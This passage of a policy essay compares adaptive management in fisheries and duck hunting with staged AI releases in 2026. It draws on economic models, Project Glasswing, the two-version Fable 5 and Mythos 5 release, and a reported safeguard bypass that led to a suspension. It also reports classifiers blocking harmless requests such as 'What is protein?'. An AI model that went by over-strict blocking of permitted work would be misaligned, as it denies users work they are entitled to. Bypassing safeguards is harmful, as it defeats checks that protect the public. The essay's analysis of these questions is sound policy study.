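Guerreiro and colleagues also ask whether the regulator's limits could be replaced by a tax on the harm a developer does to others, a remedy economists often recommend. But an optimistic developer expects little harm, so it expects to owe little tax and releases too much. A regulator could correct for this if it knew what the developer believed, but developers could lower their tax by pretending to be more worried than they were. In the model, a cap on the number of users, followed by approval or withdrawal, gives the best outcome without requiring the regulator to know the developer's beliefs.

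This policy is active in Walters and Holling's sense, since the regulator chooses the size of the first release partly to learn from it. But the model leaves out much of what would make a real experiment difficult. It has only one developer, so customers cannot leave for a rival. All the test users get the same system, so the regulator cannot compare rules. Harm is assumed to be proportional to the number of users, so a small test is always a small risk. That assumption fails when one user can harm millions. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that real harms may also be hard to measure and to link to a particular AI model.

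Two of the model's mathematical choices favour particular answers. The first is to set a below 1, which makes the first few users the most informative, so some testing is always worthwhile when immediate full release is not. Early users may be the most informative about common faults, but a hundred of them could easily reveal nothing about a rare and serious misuse. The second choice is to represent irreversible releases by giving the second period no weight. The regulator then has no reason to learn, and allows the system if its expected benefits are at least as large as its expected harms. The model does not include harm that continues after the developer has withdrawn the system.

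*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) illustrates the case of a rare harm. In its model, if AI is harmful, the chance of noticing the harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. A planner who puts the probability of harm at 5 per cent and allows 10 per cent adoption would lower that estimate only to about 4.5 per cent after a period in which no harm is seen. This is still far above the 0.2 per cent needed when L = 100.

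Gans shows that the need to learn from use can justify faster adoption. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that adoption brings a benefit of 1, that harmful AI does damage of 4, and that the planner values the second period at 0.9 of the first. Without learning, the planner would adopt AI only if the probability of harm were below 25 per cent. If the planner can learn from adoption and reverse it, full adoption is worthwhile up to a probability of about 39 per cent. At 35 per cent, for example, the planner accepts an expected loss of 0.40 in the first period for a discounted expected gain of about 0.59 in the second.

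When adoption is irreversible, the same reasoning favours adopting AI in only part of the economy. A planner who puts the probability of harm at 20 per cent would adopt AI everywhere if there were nothing to learn, but adopts it in about 69 per cent of the economy when learning is possible. A planner who puts it at 26 per cent would adopt none without the chance to learn, but adopts it in about 47 per cent of the economy with that chance. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends running more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, instead of pausing AI development.

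*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that learns about a technology's danger by waiting. A disaster may reveal that the technology is dangerous, and each year without one makes danger seem less likely, no matter how few industries have adopted it. Industries that adopt early may be unable to switch back. The best course is therefore to adopt slowly at first and faster later. If the damage from a disaster would be large and grow with the technology's abilities, faster progress in those abilities is generally a reason to adopt more slowly. There is no reason to experiment in this model, because people learn nothing extra from early use, which adds to the danger.

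Gans calls this "lab learning", and the disagreement is about which harms people can discover without releasing a model. Testers can measure in a laboratory whether a model finds software flaws, but they have much more trouble predicting how attackers will respond to a block, or how schools will change once every student has the model. Gans argues that laboratory tests can reveal only the direct effects of AI and may miss those that appear after people adapt. The case for experimenting with release rules is strongest for questions about how people will respond.

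Both kinds of learning appear in Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology at each date and can never scale it back down. The company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping the scale at each date and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. The company may scale up as slowly as it likes below the cap. Among policies with that guarantee, this is also the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later, provided the number of possible scales is finite. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) describes a similar limit on research and development, which the regulator relaxes when learning more is worth the added risk.

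These models support releasing AI in steps, most of them partly for the sake of learning. But they assume that use or time produces information at a given rate. They do not include groups under different rules, so they don't show how to tell whether a rule caused the results.

A staged release can also be worthwhile even if nobody learns anything about its risks. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Guerreiro and colleagues describe it as a restricted release meant to produce information about risks before wider use. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same programme as a head start for defenders. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reportedly used its access to find and fix 271 flaws before public release.

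In Landolt and colleagues' model, defenders need longer to test and install a repair than attackers need to exploit a flaw. If both sides receive a better AI model at the same time, attacks become more frequent and defenders gain little. If defenders receive it first, they can repair more flaws in time. For Claude Mythos Preview, the best head start was about 168 days, which lowered the frequency of attacks from 0.34 per weekly round under immediate public release to 0.27. The exact length is unreliable because the estimates of what each AI model can do came from GPT-5.1 playing five imaginary security experts.

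The developer in this model knows from the start what its system can do, so none of the benefit comes from learning. A real programme could provide both a head start and information, but the two aims can conflict. A developer would maximise the head start by giving early access to the defenders who could repair the most flaws, but it would want to make some equally capable defenders wait in order to learn what early access achieves.

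### Does waiting for evidence delay protection?

A rule-setter who accepts the case for experiments may start to demand one before every new safeguard. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of evidence can delay needed rules. They describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to put off regulation, and see similar language in debates about AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for risk management "rooted in science and fact" when he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047.

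They also argue that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose which failures to disclose. Researchers study the harms that are easiest to measure, and many of them have received money from those companies. Harms that have never happened leave no record. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made it easier for engineers to neglect the warnings. The managers of a release experiment could make a similar mistake if they took a year without incident as proof of safety.

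Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. They argue that poor understanding can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these help produce the missing evidence. Their fifteen proposals include registering advanced models, reporting serious incidents, monitoring models after release and protecting employees who report violations. A release experiment would also need much of the information these measures would provide.

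Limits on who may use a model, or for what, are mostly substantive rules, so the objection still applies to them. One reply is that an experiment can start from the stricter rule. The developer keeps the strict safeguard for almost everyone, loosens it for a small group, and extends the looser version only if the results meet a standard written down in advance. The demand for evidence then delays the loosening while the protection stays in place. In the invented example above, this would mean keeping the strict rule for 990 of the 1,000 accounts.

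This reply's success depends on the rule already in force. Walters and Holling observed that current practice usually continues when the evidence is disputed. If the strict rule is already in place, that tendency protects the public. Casper and colleagues' objection is strongest when developers have already released a model widely, because someone then has to tighten the rule without experimental proof, and the companies affected can demand a trial before they accept it.

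Starting with the strict rule also has a downside. A hospital that cannot use the best model to find flaws in its software may stay open to attack until the experiment ends. The rule-setter can limit this harm by fixing an end date and deciding beforehand which rule will apply if the results are unclear. The strict rule should remain if the looser one could cause severe and irreversible harm. If the worst likely outcome is a modest rise in nuisance or minor fraud, the rule-setter could reasonably choose the looser rule.

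## What happened when resource managers experimented

Resource managers have seldom varied a harvest on purpose to learn from it. Most of the experiments ecologists proposed never got past the planning stage. The duck-hunting programme described earlier is one of the few to have run for decades, but its managers learn from changes that nobody made as a test.

### How many experiments took place

In 1990 Walters and Holling named agriculture and fisheries as the main users of active strategies. Agronomists compared treatments and crop rotations in field trials, and fishery agencies varied harvest rates and hatchery systems. Later counts are discouraging. *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems* (Walters 1997) reviewed 25 planning exercises from the previous twenty years. Seven led to fairly large experiments, only two of which had adequate controls and replication.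 In two other cases the planners could not think of a practical experiment. The remaining 16 either vanished without a visible product or got stuck refining their models.

A large experiment on how fishing affects the Great Barrier Reef was in progress at the time. Ten years later, Walters (2007), in *Is adaptive management helping to solve fisheries problems?*, reported more than 100 attempts at adaptive management, on problems ranging from restoring endangered desert fish to protecting the reef. Most had failed, in the sense that nobody ever carried out an experimental programme.

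Westgate and colleagues searched the scientific literature in October 2011 and found 1,336 relevant articles that mentioned adaptive management. Only 61 claimed to describe a real project, and these covered 54 projects. The articles reported quantitative results for half of the projects, and for 13 they also referred to a model of the system that managers could compare with those results.

Only four of these 13 projects included all six steps the reviewers looked for: setting goals, listing options, planning the analysis, trying at least two actions, monitoring regularly and adjusting practice in response. The four were the American duck programme, the return of the rare hihi songbird to an island in New Zealand, the restoration of sand-mined land in Australia, and a British project on farm conservation schemes. Westgate and colleagues count four projects that lasted longer than ten years,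 but they list durations above ten years for only three.

Few of the 13 were presented as active adaptive management, and none involved a fishery. The absence of fisheries is odd, because the method began there. It may partly reflect the search, which would have missed an agency that varied its catch limits without calling this adaptive management. The review may also have come too early for some projects, since another 58 articles described work still being set up.

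Reports from the projects that did go ahead are more positive. Among 187 papers from 2009 that mention adaptive management of natural resources, 15 reported carrying it out. Nine of the 15 reported success, one reported failure and five reported neither. But none compared the outcome with what ordinary management would have achieved, so even the successes do not show that the method was worth the extra effort.

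### Thirty years of duck seasons

The US Fish and Wildlife Service has set duck-hunting rules adaptively since 1995. It divides the country into four flyways, or migration routes, and bases the rules for the two middle ones on the mallards that breed in the middle of the continent. For most of that time, biologists described these mallards with four rival models, which came from two disagreements.

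One was the dispute over whether hunting deaths are additive, coming on top of natural deaths, or compensatory, mostly replacing them. The other was about how sharply breeding success falls as the population grows.

The biologists gave all four models equal weight in 1995 and adjusted the weights after each year's count. By 2019 they had put more than 99 per cent of the weight on the models in which crowding has only a weak effect on breeding, as the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service reported. They had learned much less about hunting. The additive models had 72 per cent of the weight and the compensatory ones 28 per cent, so 24 years of data had multiplied the odds in favour of additive deaths by only about 2.6. One good year in a single treated lake shifted the odds by about as much in the previous section's example, although that lake is hypothetical and ducks are harder to study.

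A made-up example shows one likely reason. Suppose hunters shoot 11 of every 100 ducks each year, and 62 of the 100 are alive a year later. The additive account explains this by saying that 30 per cent of the ducks that escape the hunters die of other causes. The compensatory account says that 38 of the 100 would have died anyway. The two accounts disagree only if the harvest changes:

| Ducks shot per 100 | Survivors if hunting is additive | Survivors if hunting is compensatory |
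|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 62 |
| 11 | 62 | 62 |
| 20 | 56 | 62 |

In practice the harvest hardly changed. Each year the Service chooses from a few standard packages of season lengths and bag limits, which have stayed essentially the same since 1997. It chose the most generous package, called "liberal", every year from 2002 to 2006. In those seasons hunters took an average of 11.3 per cent of adult male mallards from the mid-continent population, according to the Service. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) again identifies the liberal package as the best choice for the 2025 season, with an expected harvest of 11 per cent.

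The number of mallards, by contrast, has ranged from about 6 million to 12 million since 1992, so the biologists could observe breeding at very different population sizes without arranging anything. That variation was what they needed to study births, but only the managers could have created comparable variation in hunting.

To do so, the Service might have imposed a short season, or none, in years when its models did not call for one. The state agencies would probably have objected. In 2003, at the request of the councils that represent them, the Service agreed not to close the season while there were at least 5.5 million mallards, a level above which it judged closures unnecessary. When biologists redefined the population in 2008, they first converted this threshold to 5.25 million. Simulations then suggested that closed seasons would become 70 per cent more frequent, and the Service settled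 on 4.75 million instead. Given this reluctance to risk more closures, the Service is unlikely to close a season just to gain information.

All four models predicted too small a rise in the population from 1998 to 1999, perhaps because each left out something important. Biologists revised them extensively in 2002 to correct an apparent upward bias in survival and reproductive rates, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *AHM Report 2005* (2005). *Evaluating Mallard Adaptive Management Models with Time Series* (2004), which examined how the weights behave when the true model is known, warned of "erroneous learning" and recommended adding models with different mathematical forms. The Service also cautions that a model can predict well for reasons that have little to do with the biology it is meant to represent.

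The pandemic then prevented the main surveys in 2020 and 2021, so the biologists had no new counts for adjusting the weights. By the 2024 season, they had replaced the four models with a single one, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management Hunting Season Report 2024*. They now estimate how much hunting adds to deaths and how strongly crowding limits births, allowing each quantity to fall anywhere within a range. This is sensible, since the question may have no all-or-nothing answer, but it means the comparison of the four models ended without settling the argument about hunting.

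A better model can still change the rules. For pintails, another species of duck, the limit in the 2024 season was one bird per hunter per day. The calculated limit rose to three for 2025, after several years of work on a new population model and strategy. The survey estimate had fallen from 2.22 million pintails to 1.97 million, so the higher limit came from the new analysis, not a larger population. Whether or not anyone intended it, the change also gives biologists a difference in harvest to learn from.

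The old argument about hunting continues. *Mallard Population Estimate Hits 33-Year Low*, a September 2026 article from the hunting outlet Split Reed, covers the latest count. In Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook*, scientists and biologists blame drought and wetland loss, and reject the claim that current hunting rules are responsible. Ducks Unlimited expects the Service to recommend liberal seasons everywhere again for 2027–28. The scientists may well be right, but their evidence is weaker than it would have been if the harvest rate had varied instead of staying near 11 per cent.

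Small variations might not have cost much. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service reports in *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026) that yearly adjustments to season lengths and bag limits have had minimal and highly variable economic effects, and that the number of hunters stays stable. But small variations teach little, for the reasons given in the previous section.

The same document shows how much administration even a passive programme needs. The Service used to publish at least four rulemaking documents every year, and between 2018 and 2025 it issued the last of them an average of seven days before the season opened. Under the new process, which it finalised in August 2026, it will issue a memorandum every three years, or sooner if the data justify a change. It will still survey the birds and decide on harvest levels every year.

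### Two salmon programmes

The sockeye salmon of the Fraser River in British Columbia were an early candidate for an active experiment. Years of fishing had greatly reduced them. In 1976 Walters and Hilborn suggested that the river's many separate stocks could recover to much larger and more productive levels. The rival hypothesis was that the stocks were already about as productive as they could be. Walters and Hilborn recommended that the Canadian government reduce fishing to find out which was right.

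According to Walters, government biologists responded with a proposal that would cost the fishing industry much less. They would increase the number of spawning fish at only one or a few sites and see whether more young fish resulted. Walters and Hilborn objected that the results would be misleading. Salmon had abandoned many of their old spawning grounds and might return only when fish were crowded across the whole river, so a test at one site could not show whether they would.

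They had some evidence from another species. Early in the twentieth century, a landslide blocked the river and almost eliminated pink salmon from its upper part. In the early 1950s, observers saw a few thousand spawning in one upstream tributary. By the late 1980s, several million were returning to the upper river. Studying only the crowded sites downstream would have given a biologist no reason to predict this recovery.

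An experiment with AI release rules could miss a large effect in the same way. Attackers may never hear about a safeguard that a developer loosens for a few hundred accounts, but they may share methods and build tools around the change if the developer makes it for everyone.

Managers of the Fraser did eventually adopt an active approach. Walters and Holling credit scientists and managers with agreeing to draw up a decision table instead of defending their favourite models. Walters and Holling give no results from the experiment, so the Fraser is stronger evidence that people can agree to run an experiment than that they learned from it.

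The Salmonid Enhancement Program, the Canadian hatchery project described earlier, failed in a different way. It had funding, and its managers made what Walters and Holling call an admirable commitment to monitoring. They put coded wire tags in young hatchery fish to measure how many survived at sea. But engineering and cost-benefit calculations led them to favour large hatcheries over the planned comparison between treatments.

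When survival collapsed, most noticeably among chinook salmon, the programme's defenders argued that hatchery fish might be more sensitive than wild ones to a warm ocean, for example because they carried more of the diseases that warm water brings out. Research could rule out one disease after another without refuting this, because some other mechanism might always be responsible. Walters and Holling estimate that settling the question by opening hatcheries in different years would have taken about 25 years, whereas the programme had allowed ten.

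A few hatcheries opened later, in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and they seemed to be following the same path from high survival to low. The ocean had been warm since the late 1970s, so warmth alone does not easily explain why the newer hatcheries did well at first. This evidence counts against the programme's defenders, but it came from a handful of sites that nobody had chosen as a test, and the defenders could still blame the ocean. Walters and Holling complain more broadly that supporters of any policy can use such an argument to explain away its failures and delay the alternatives, often at great cost.

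### Why so few experiments went ahead

Many agencies preferred to keep modelling. In seven of the cases Walters reviewed in 1997, the first planning workshop led to heavy and continuing investment in data and simulations instead of an experiment. An agency's representative at one workshop called its simple models "toy models" that "real models" should eventually replace.

Walters doubts that more detailed models predict better, because errors in a population model multiply. To predict how many young fish each adult will produce, a biologist might multiply the number of eggs by the survival rates of eggs, fry and older juveniles. If each of these four numbers is 20 per cent too high, the prediction will be about twice the true figure. A more detailed model needs more such numbers, usually with less data to support each one. Walters also cites a team that thought detailed fish models could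 be reasonably accurate and much cheaper than adaptive management. The team based this on models that researchers had tested by changing river flows, which is itself an adaptive management experiment.

Money was another obstacle, particularly for monitoring. In 2007, Walters traced most of the failures to three causes: agencies lacked the resources for the extra monitoring that large experiments need, decision-makers would not admit uncertainty, and nobody was willing to do the hard work of planning and leading a complicated new programme. Williams and Brown add that managers often start monitoring well but fail to keep it up. Some believe they already know what to do, so they regard monitoring as a waste of money that they could spend on conservation.

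Resource managers are reluctant to admit uncertainty partly because many of them, according to Williams and Brown, feel that doing so amounts to confessing incompetence. In *What Can Adaptive Management Do for Our Fish, Forests, Food, and Biodiversity?*, Parma considers habitually underestimating uncertainty worse than the uncertainty itself, because it makes people too confident in their forecasts. An official who has publicly defended a quota as scientifically correct cannot easily propose to test it.

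Experiments also looked risky because they might hurt a sensitive species or reduce a catch. Walters accepts this concern in many settings, but says it often rests on the false assumption that a sound and safe alternative exists. If the present policy is slowly harming the stock, keeping it is also a risk, though officials are less likely to be blamed for it.

Walters accuses researchers and managers of "deplorable self-interest" for treating experiments as a threat to their existing research projects and management regimes. Conservationists also disagreed among themselves. Some endangered species have done well under artificial conditions, and an experiment to restore natural conditions would put those species at risk. Walters thinks such conflicts had become a bigger barrier than the familiar ones between conservation and industry.

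Finally, results can take longer than a scientist's career to arrive. Walters and Holling call for institutions that can continue a study after the scientists who began it retire, and for incentives to keep researchers involved. Academic credit has provided little incentive. Westgate and colleagues compared the 61 articles about real projects with other articles from the same journals and found no significant difference in how often scientists cited the two groups.

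AI developers would avoid some of these problems. They already record what users ask, and a comparison between accounts might take weeks, while experiments on salmon take decades. But like a fishery agency, a company that has told the public its safeguards work has a motive not to test them openly.

### Is the method at fault?

Supporters of adaptive management can reply that the institutions failed, not the method. Most of the failures happened before any experiment began, so they cannot show that experiments do not work. Tight budgets, quarrelling interest groups and weak leadership also damage ordinary management. None of the 15 reports from 2009 identified cost or opposition from interested groups as what had stopped the work.

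That last point is weaker than it looks, because projects stopped by their costs seldom produce reports. Some of the obstacles do come from the method itself. Active management requires officials to say publicly that they may be wrong, and to accept a loss now for knowledge that may be useful only to their successors. Conventional managers can usually avoid both. The reply is therefore a better defense of the logic of experimenting than of the advice to experiment, which has to work in existing institutions.

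It also does not cover every failure. The Salmonid Enhancement Program had funding and good data, but its managers still could not tell whether poor results came from bad policy or poor ocean conditions. Walters and Holling accept that this uncertainty is unavoidable in some systems. Where there is only one system, and society would not tolerate a change large enough to give a clear answer, they expect managers to remain in a "twilight of uncertainty" about how much their own actions matter.

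### What the working programmes had in common

The successful experiments are too few and too loosely described to support a firm list of what an experiment needs to succeed. Some features recur among them, though, and the absence of these features helps explain several of the failures.

One is a decision that managers have to make repeatedly, with measurements arriving in time for the next round. The Fish and Wildlife Service must set the duck season every year, and it collects its data whether or not it wants to test anything. The other working examples that Williams and Brown describe also concern decisions that managers can revisit, including the flow of water in the Tallapoosa River in Alabama, visitors' access to parts of Denali National Park where golden eagles live, and the commercial catch of horseshoe crabs in Delaware Bay, which affects the red knot, a shorebird.

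Another is a short list of hypotheses worth testing. Walters and Holling show how to shorten such a list with an example from the forests of eastern Canada. The spruce budworm, an insect that kills fir trees, had begun to attack young stands that it used to spare. One proposed explanation was that tropical deforestation had killed many of the migratory birds that eat budworms. Holling used existing models to show that the birds would have to decline by more than two-thirds to cause such outbreaks. Birdwatchers and professional census-takers would almost certainly have noticed a decline that large, so bird losses could not be the main and only cause. Holling could reject this explanation without an experiment, and anyone planning one could concentrate on the others, such as warmer and drier springs.

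Managers also need enough similar units to compare. In the Columbia River Basin in the north-western United States, planners were developing an adaptive programme for salmon at a cost of $100 million a year. They could repeat habitat improvements in many small streams, and large hatcheries at least a few times. But lower catches at sea and better fish passages at the dams near the river's mouth would affect every stock upstream at once, disturbing any smaller experiment under way. Walters and Holling propose nesting the experiments, with many comparisons between streams inside a few comparisons between larger areas. An AI developer's options form a similar hierarchy. It can vary a classifier's threshold between thousands of accounts, but publishing a model's weights changes the conditions for all of them.

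The last condition is that the people affected accept the plan and that somebody commits to measuring the results. Agreement was decisive on the Fraser, but it is not enough on its own. In a comment published with *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, Walters is not surprised that an active test of policies did very well when the people affected took part. He contrasts it with California's Marine Life Protection Act, which required an adaptive approach to the state's marine protected areas. Many groups helped choose the size and location of those areas, but few showed much interest in the monitoring that would reveal which areas, if any, were doing any good.

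## How AI release rules changed in 2026 and what was learned

AI developers often say that they learn from releasing their models. OpenAI uses the term "iterative deployment" for releasing increasingly capable systems and using its experience with each one to make the next safer. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government changed release rules many times, so there is now a fair amount of evidence about how much anyone learns this way.

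### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden leap. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that, on this view, developers can only practise for the leap by treating present systems with more caution than the systems' abilities seem to warrant. The company now expects AGI to be one point in a series of steadily improving systems. If so, the way to make the next system safe is to study how people use and misuse the current one. Gradual release also gives society time to adapt. OpenAI accepts that a future model's risks may be unacceptable despite its benefits, and that it might then restrict the model to trusted users or release only tools the model had developed.

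Experience supports part of this argument. OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its models in June 2020, and about two years later it reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. Testers would have struggled to find these forms in advance because they were looking for others.

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, a text generator, in stages, publishing four successively larger versions. At the end it reported no strong evidence of misuse but admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. Several outside researchers had meanwhile replicated the model in whole or in part, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which made it harder to tell whether the delay had achieved anything.

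Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history in a later account of its approach (Fortune, 2025). He argued that the new account inclines OpenAI to release a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Casper and colleagues have a similar worry about governments that wait for proof before they regulate.

A developer that watches its users closely can discover failures nobody expected, but it needs a comparison to learn whether a different rule would have worked better. The table applies the four-question test to the main changes of 2026, based on the companies' public statements.

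| Date | Change | Rival hypotheses stated | Rule varied to separate them | Comparison | Response settled in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview goes only to vetted partners | No | No | Before and after | No |
| 9 June | One model becomes Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted users | No | No | Two unlike groups | Partly |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 goes to about 20 partners | Questions only | No | No | No |
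| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier | No | No | Laboratory tests | No |
| 20 July | OpenAI reports that it paused and restored an internal model | No | No | Replayed tasks | No |
| 7 August | Anthropic narrows Fable 5's biology classifier | No | No | Laboratory tests | Partly |
| September | Anthropic loosens its cybersecurity safeguards | No | No | Old and new safeguards | Partly |

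"Partly" means Anthropic said beforehand that it intended to loosen a safeguard, but not what evidence would justify it. None of the changes was active adaptive management. Most resemble the passive kind, though the companies rarely stated their expectations precisely enough to check.

### Vetted partners and the shortage of repairs

In April, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model was so much more capable than its predecessor. Instead, the company gave access to about 50 organisations in Project Glasswing, the programme described earlier as a head start for defenders.

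Anthropic published the first results on 22 May, in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners had together found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity, and several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They found that 90.6 per cent were real, but that only 62.4 per cent were of high or critical severity.

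The more useful discovery was that repairs lagged behind reports. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed only 75. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. The count was low partly because many reports were recent, and some repairs may have gone unnoticed. Even so, Anthropic concluded that the main constraint was now a shortage of people to check and fix flaws, rather than the difficulty of finding them.

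The rule gives defenders a head start, which helps only if they can use the time to make repairs, so admitting more organisations that are good at finding flaws may achieve less than helping maintainers fix them. In June Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them, and in August it announced $35 million in credits for open-source security, beginning with a few pilot grants to learn which approaches worked.

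Nobody has shown how many attacks the restricted release prevented. The published figures count flaws found and fixed. In the best-known comparison, Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox flaws while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with the older Claude Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. This is evidence that the newer model is better at finding flaws, but deciding who should have it would require comparing organisations that had the model with similar ones that did not.

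Such organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Anthropic could have chosen at random which equally suitable candidates to admit first and compared how quickly each group made its software safer, but it chose partners by importance. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 further partners on 2 June and estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included industries that the first had largely lacked, such as power, water and health care. These are good reasons for admitting them, but they also mean that the two groups would have differed even if access had no effect.

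OpenAI took the opposite approach that spring. Neowin reported that OpenAI had broadened access to its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to thousands of developers. Comparing results under one company's narrow rule and the other's broad rule could not have shown how many users to admit, because the models differed in ability and the companies had different customers.

### One model under two rules

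On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but its classifiers sent requests about cybersecurity and most of those about biology and chemistry to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. They did the same with suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities. Claude Mythos 5 lacked these cybersecurity safeguards and went to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Anthropic also began keeping records of all use of both versions for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests and identify harmless requests that its classifiers were catching.

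Fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5 per cent of Fable 5 sessions on average, but the safeguards were very strict. The classifiers also block a range of requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Anthropic can make this margin wider or narrower, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* gives "What is protein?" as an example of how strict the filters were. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic expected to reduce the number of fallbacks on harmless requests as it continued testing after the launch.

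Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 comes close to a controlled experiment because they are the same model, so any difference in their effects cannot come from underlying ability. It can still come from their users, since Anthropic had selected the users of Mythos 5 for the importance of their software and the quality of their security.

Suppose that, whichever version they use, security teams at large infrastructure companies repair 80 flaws a month and ordinary business customers repair 20. An analyst who compared the two groups would find four times as many repairs under the looser rule and might credit the rule, even though it had no effect.

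Comparisons of misuse have the same problem. Vetted companies are unlikely to attack anyone, so a year without an attack by a Mythos 5 user would be weak evidence of what the public would do with the same freedom. Both biases make the looser rule look better than it is. For a clean comparison, Anthropic would have to take organisations that all qualified for Mythos 5, give it to a random half, and leave the rest with Fable 5 for a time.

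Laboratory tests avoid the selection problem, because testers can set both versions the same tasks. In Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next pair of models in September, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent on a set of coding tasks and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent. The gap is a rough estimate of how much the stricter safeguards lower performance on that work. On a set of scientific tasks in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the November models scored 74.6 and 75.3 per cent. That difference is too small to mean much, since Anthropic had earlier estimated a standard error of about four points for each model on the same benchmark. Such tests measure only how much the safeguards reduce performance, not whether they stop attackers or drive away frustrated customers.

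### The suspension of Fable 5

Before the launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards. They found no method that worked across many kinds of harmful request, although the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one. Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower method. When the US government learned of this, it applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so on 12 June it suspended both models for everyone.

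The government let Mythos 5 return first. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access in late June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with an additional classifier aimed at the reported technique.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the interim the company gave the tasks in Amazon's report to older and weaker models, many of which identified the same flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, every model tested could do the same. This was the right comparison because the danger of the bypass depended on how much it added to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic had a strong interest in the result, but the test is simple enough for others to repeat.

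The effects of the remedy are less clear. The new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more often, so nobody outside the company can weigh those false alarms against the classifier's benefit, which was small if Anthropic was right about the bypass. The 99 per cent figure also covers only one known technique and does not measure what people do after a block. That mattered a great deal in the earlier example, where attackers kept rewording their requests.

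Everyone received the new classifier at the same time. If Anthropic had kept the old one for a random group of users for a few weeks, it could have measured how much legitimate work the change interrupted. The government might well have refused to allow this, since it had just withdrawn the model over the old safeguards.

The suspension was a drastic rule change, but its effect on cyberattacks is hard to measure. All public users of Fable 5 lost access together for 19 days, which left no comparison group, and attackers could turn to other models. When Mythos 5 returned, partners abroad had to wait longer for access than American partners. This created two groups to compare, but the government had separated them by country, so they probably differed in other ways too.

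The episode also showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic and its partners have since drafted a scale from 0 to 4, based on how much a bypass adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to put to use and how easy it is to find. Anthropic proposes to base its response on the score, which would help settle in advance what to do when a new bypass is found.

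One of its examples shows how quickly such a measure can change. Suppose a bypass lets a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could find the flaw at the time, the bypass would have been serious. Today the same bypass would score zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A developer comparing two safeguards tested a year apart could therefore find a difference in severity even if the model had behaved identically.

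### GPT-5.6 and its first 20 partners

While Anthropic's models were offline, White House officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The preview of GPT-5.6 began on 26 June, and The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reported that it had 20 partners. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI supplied names and the government gave feedback on them. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push* that the models were generally available by 10 July.

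OpenAI was unusually clear about what it wanted to learn. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said the preview would help test whether the safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their normal work. It did not predict either result. The preview was much better suited to the second question, because twenty organisations can generate many requests and their staff can report which ones the safeguards wrongly delayed or blocked.

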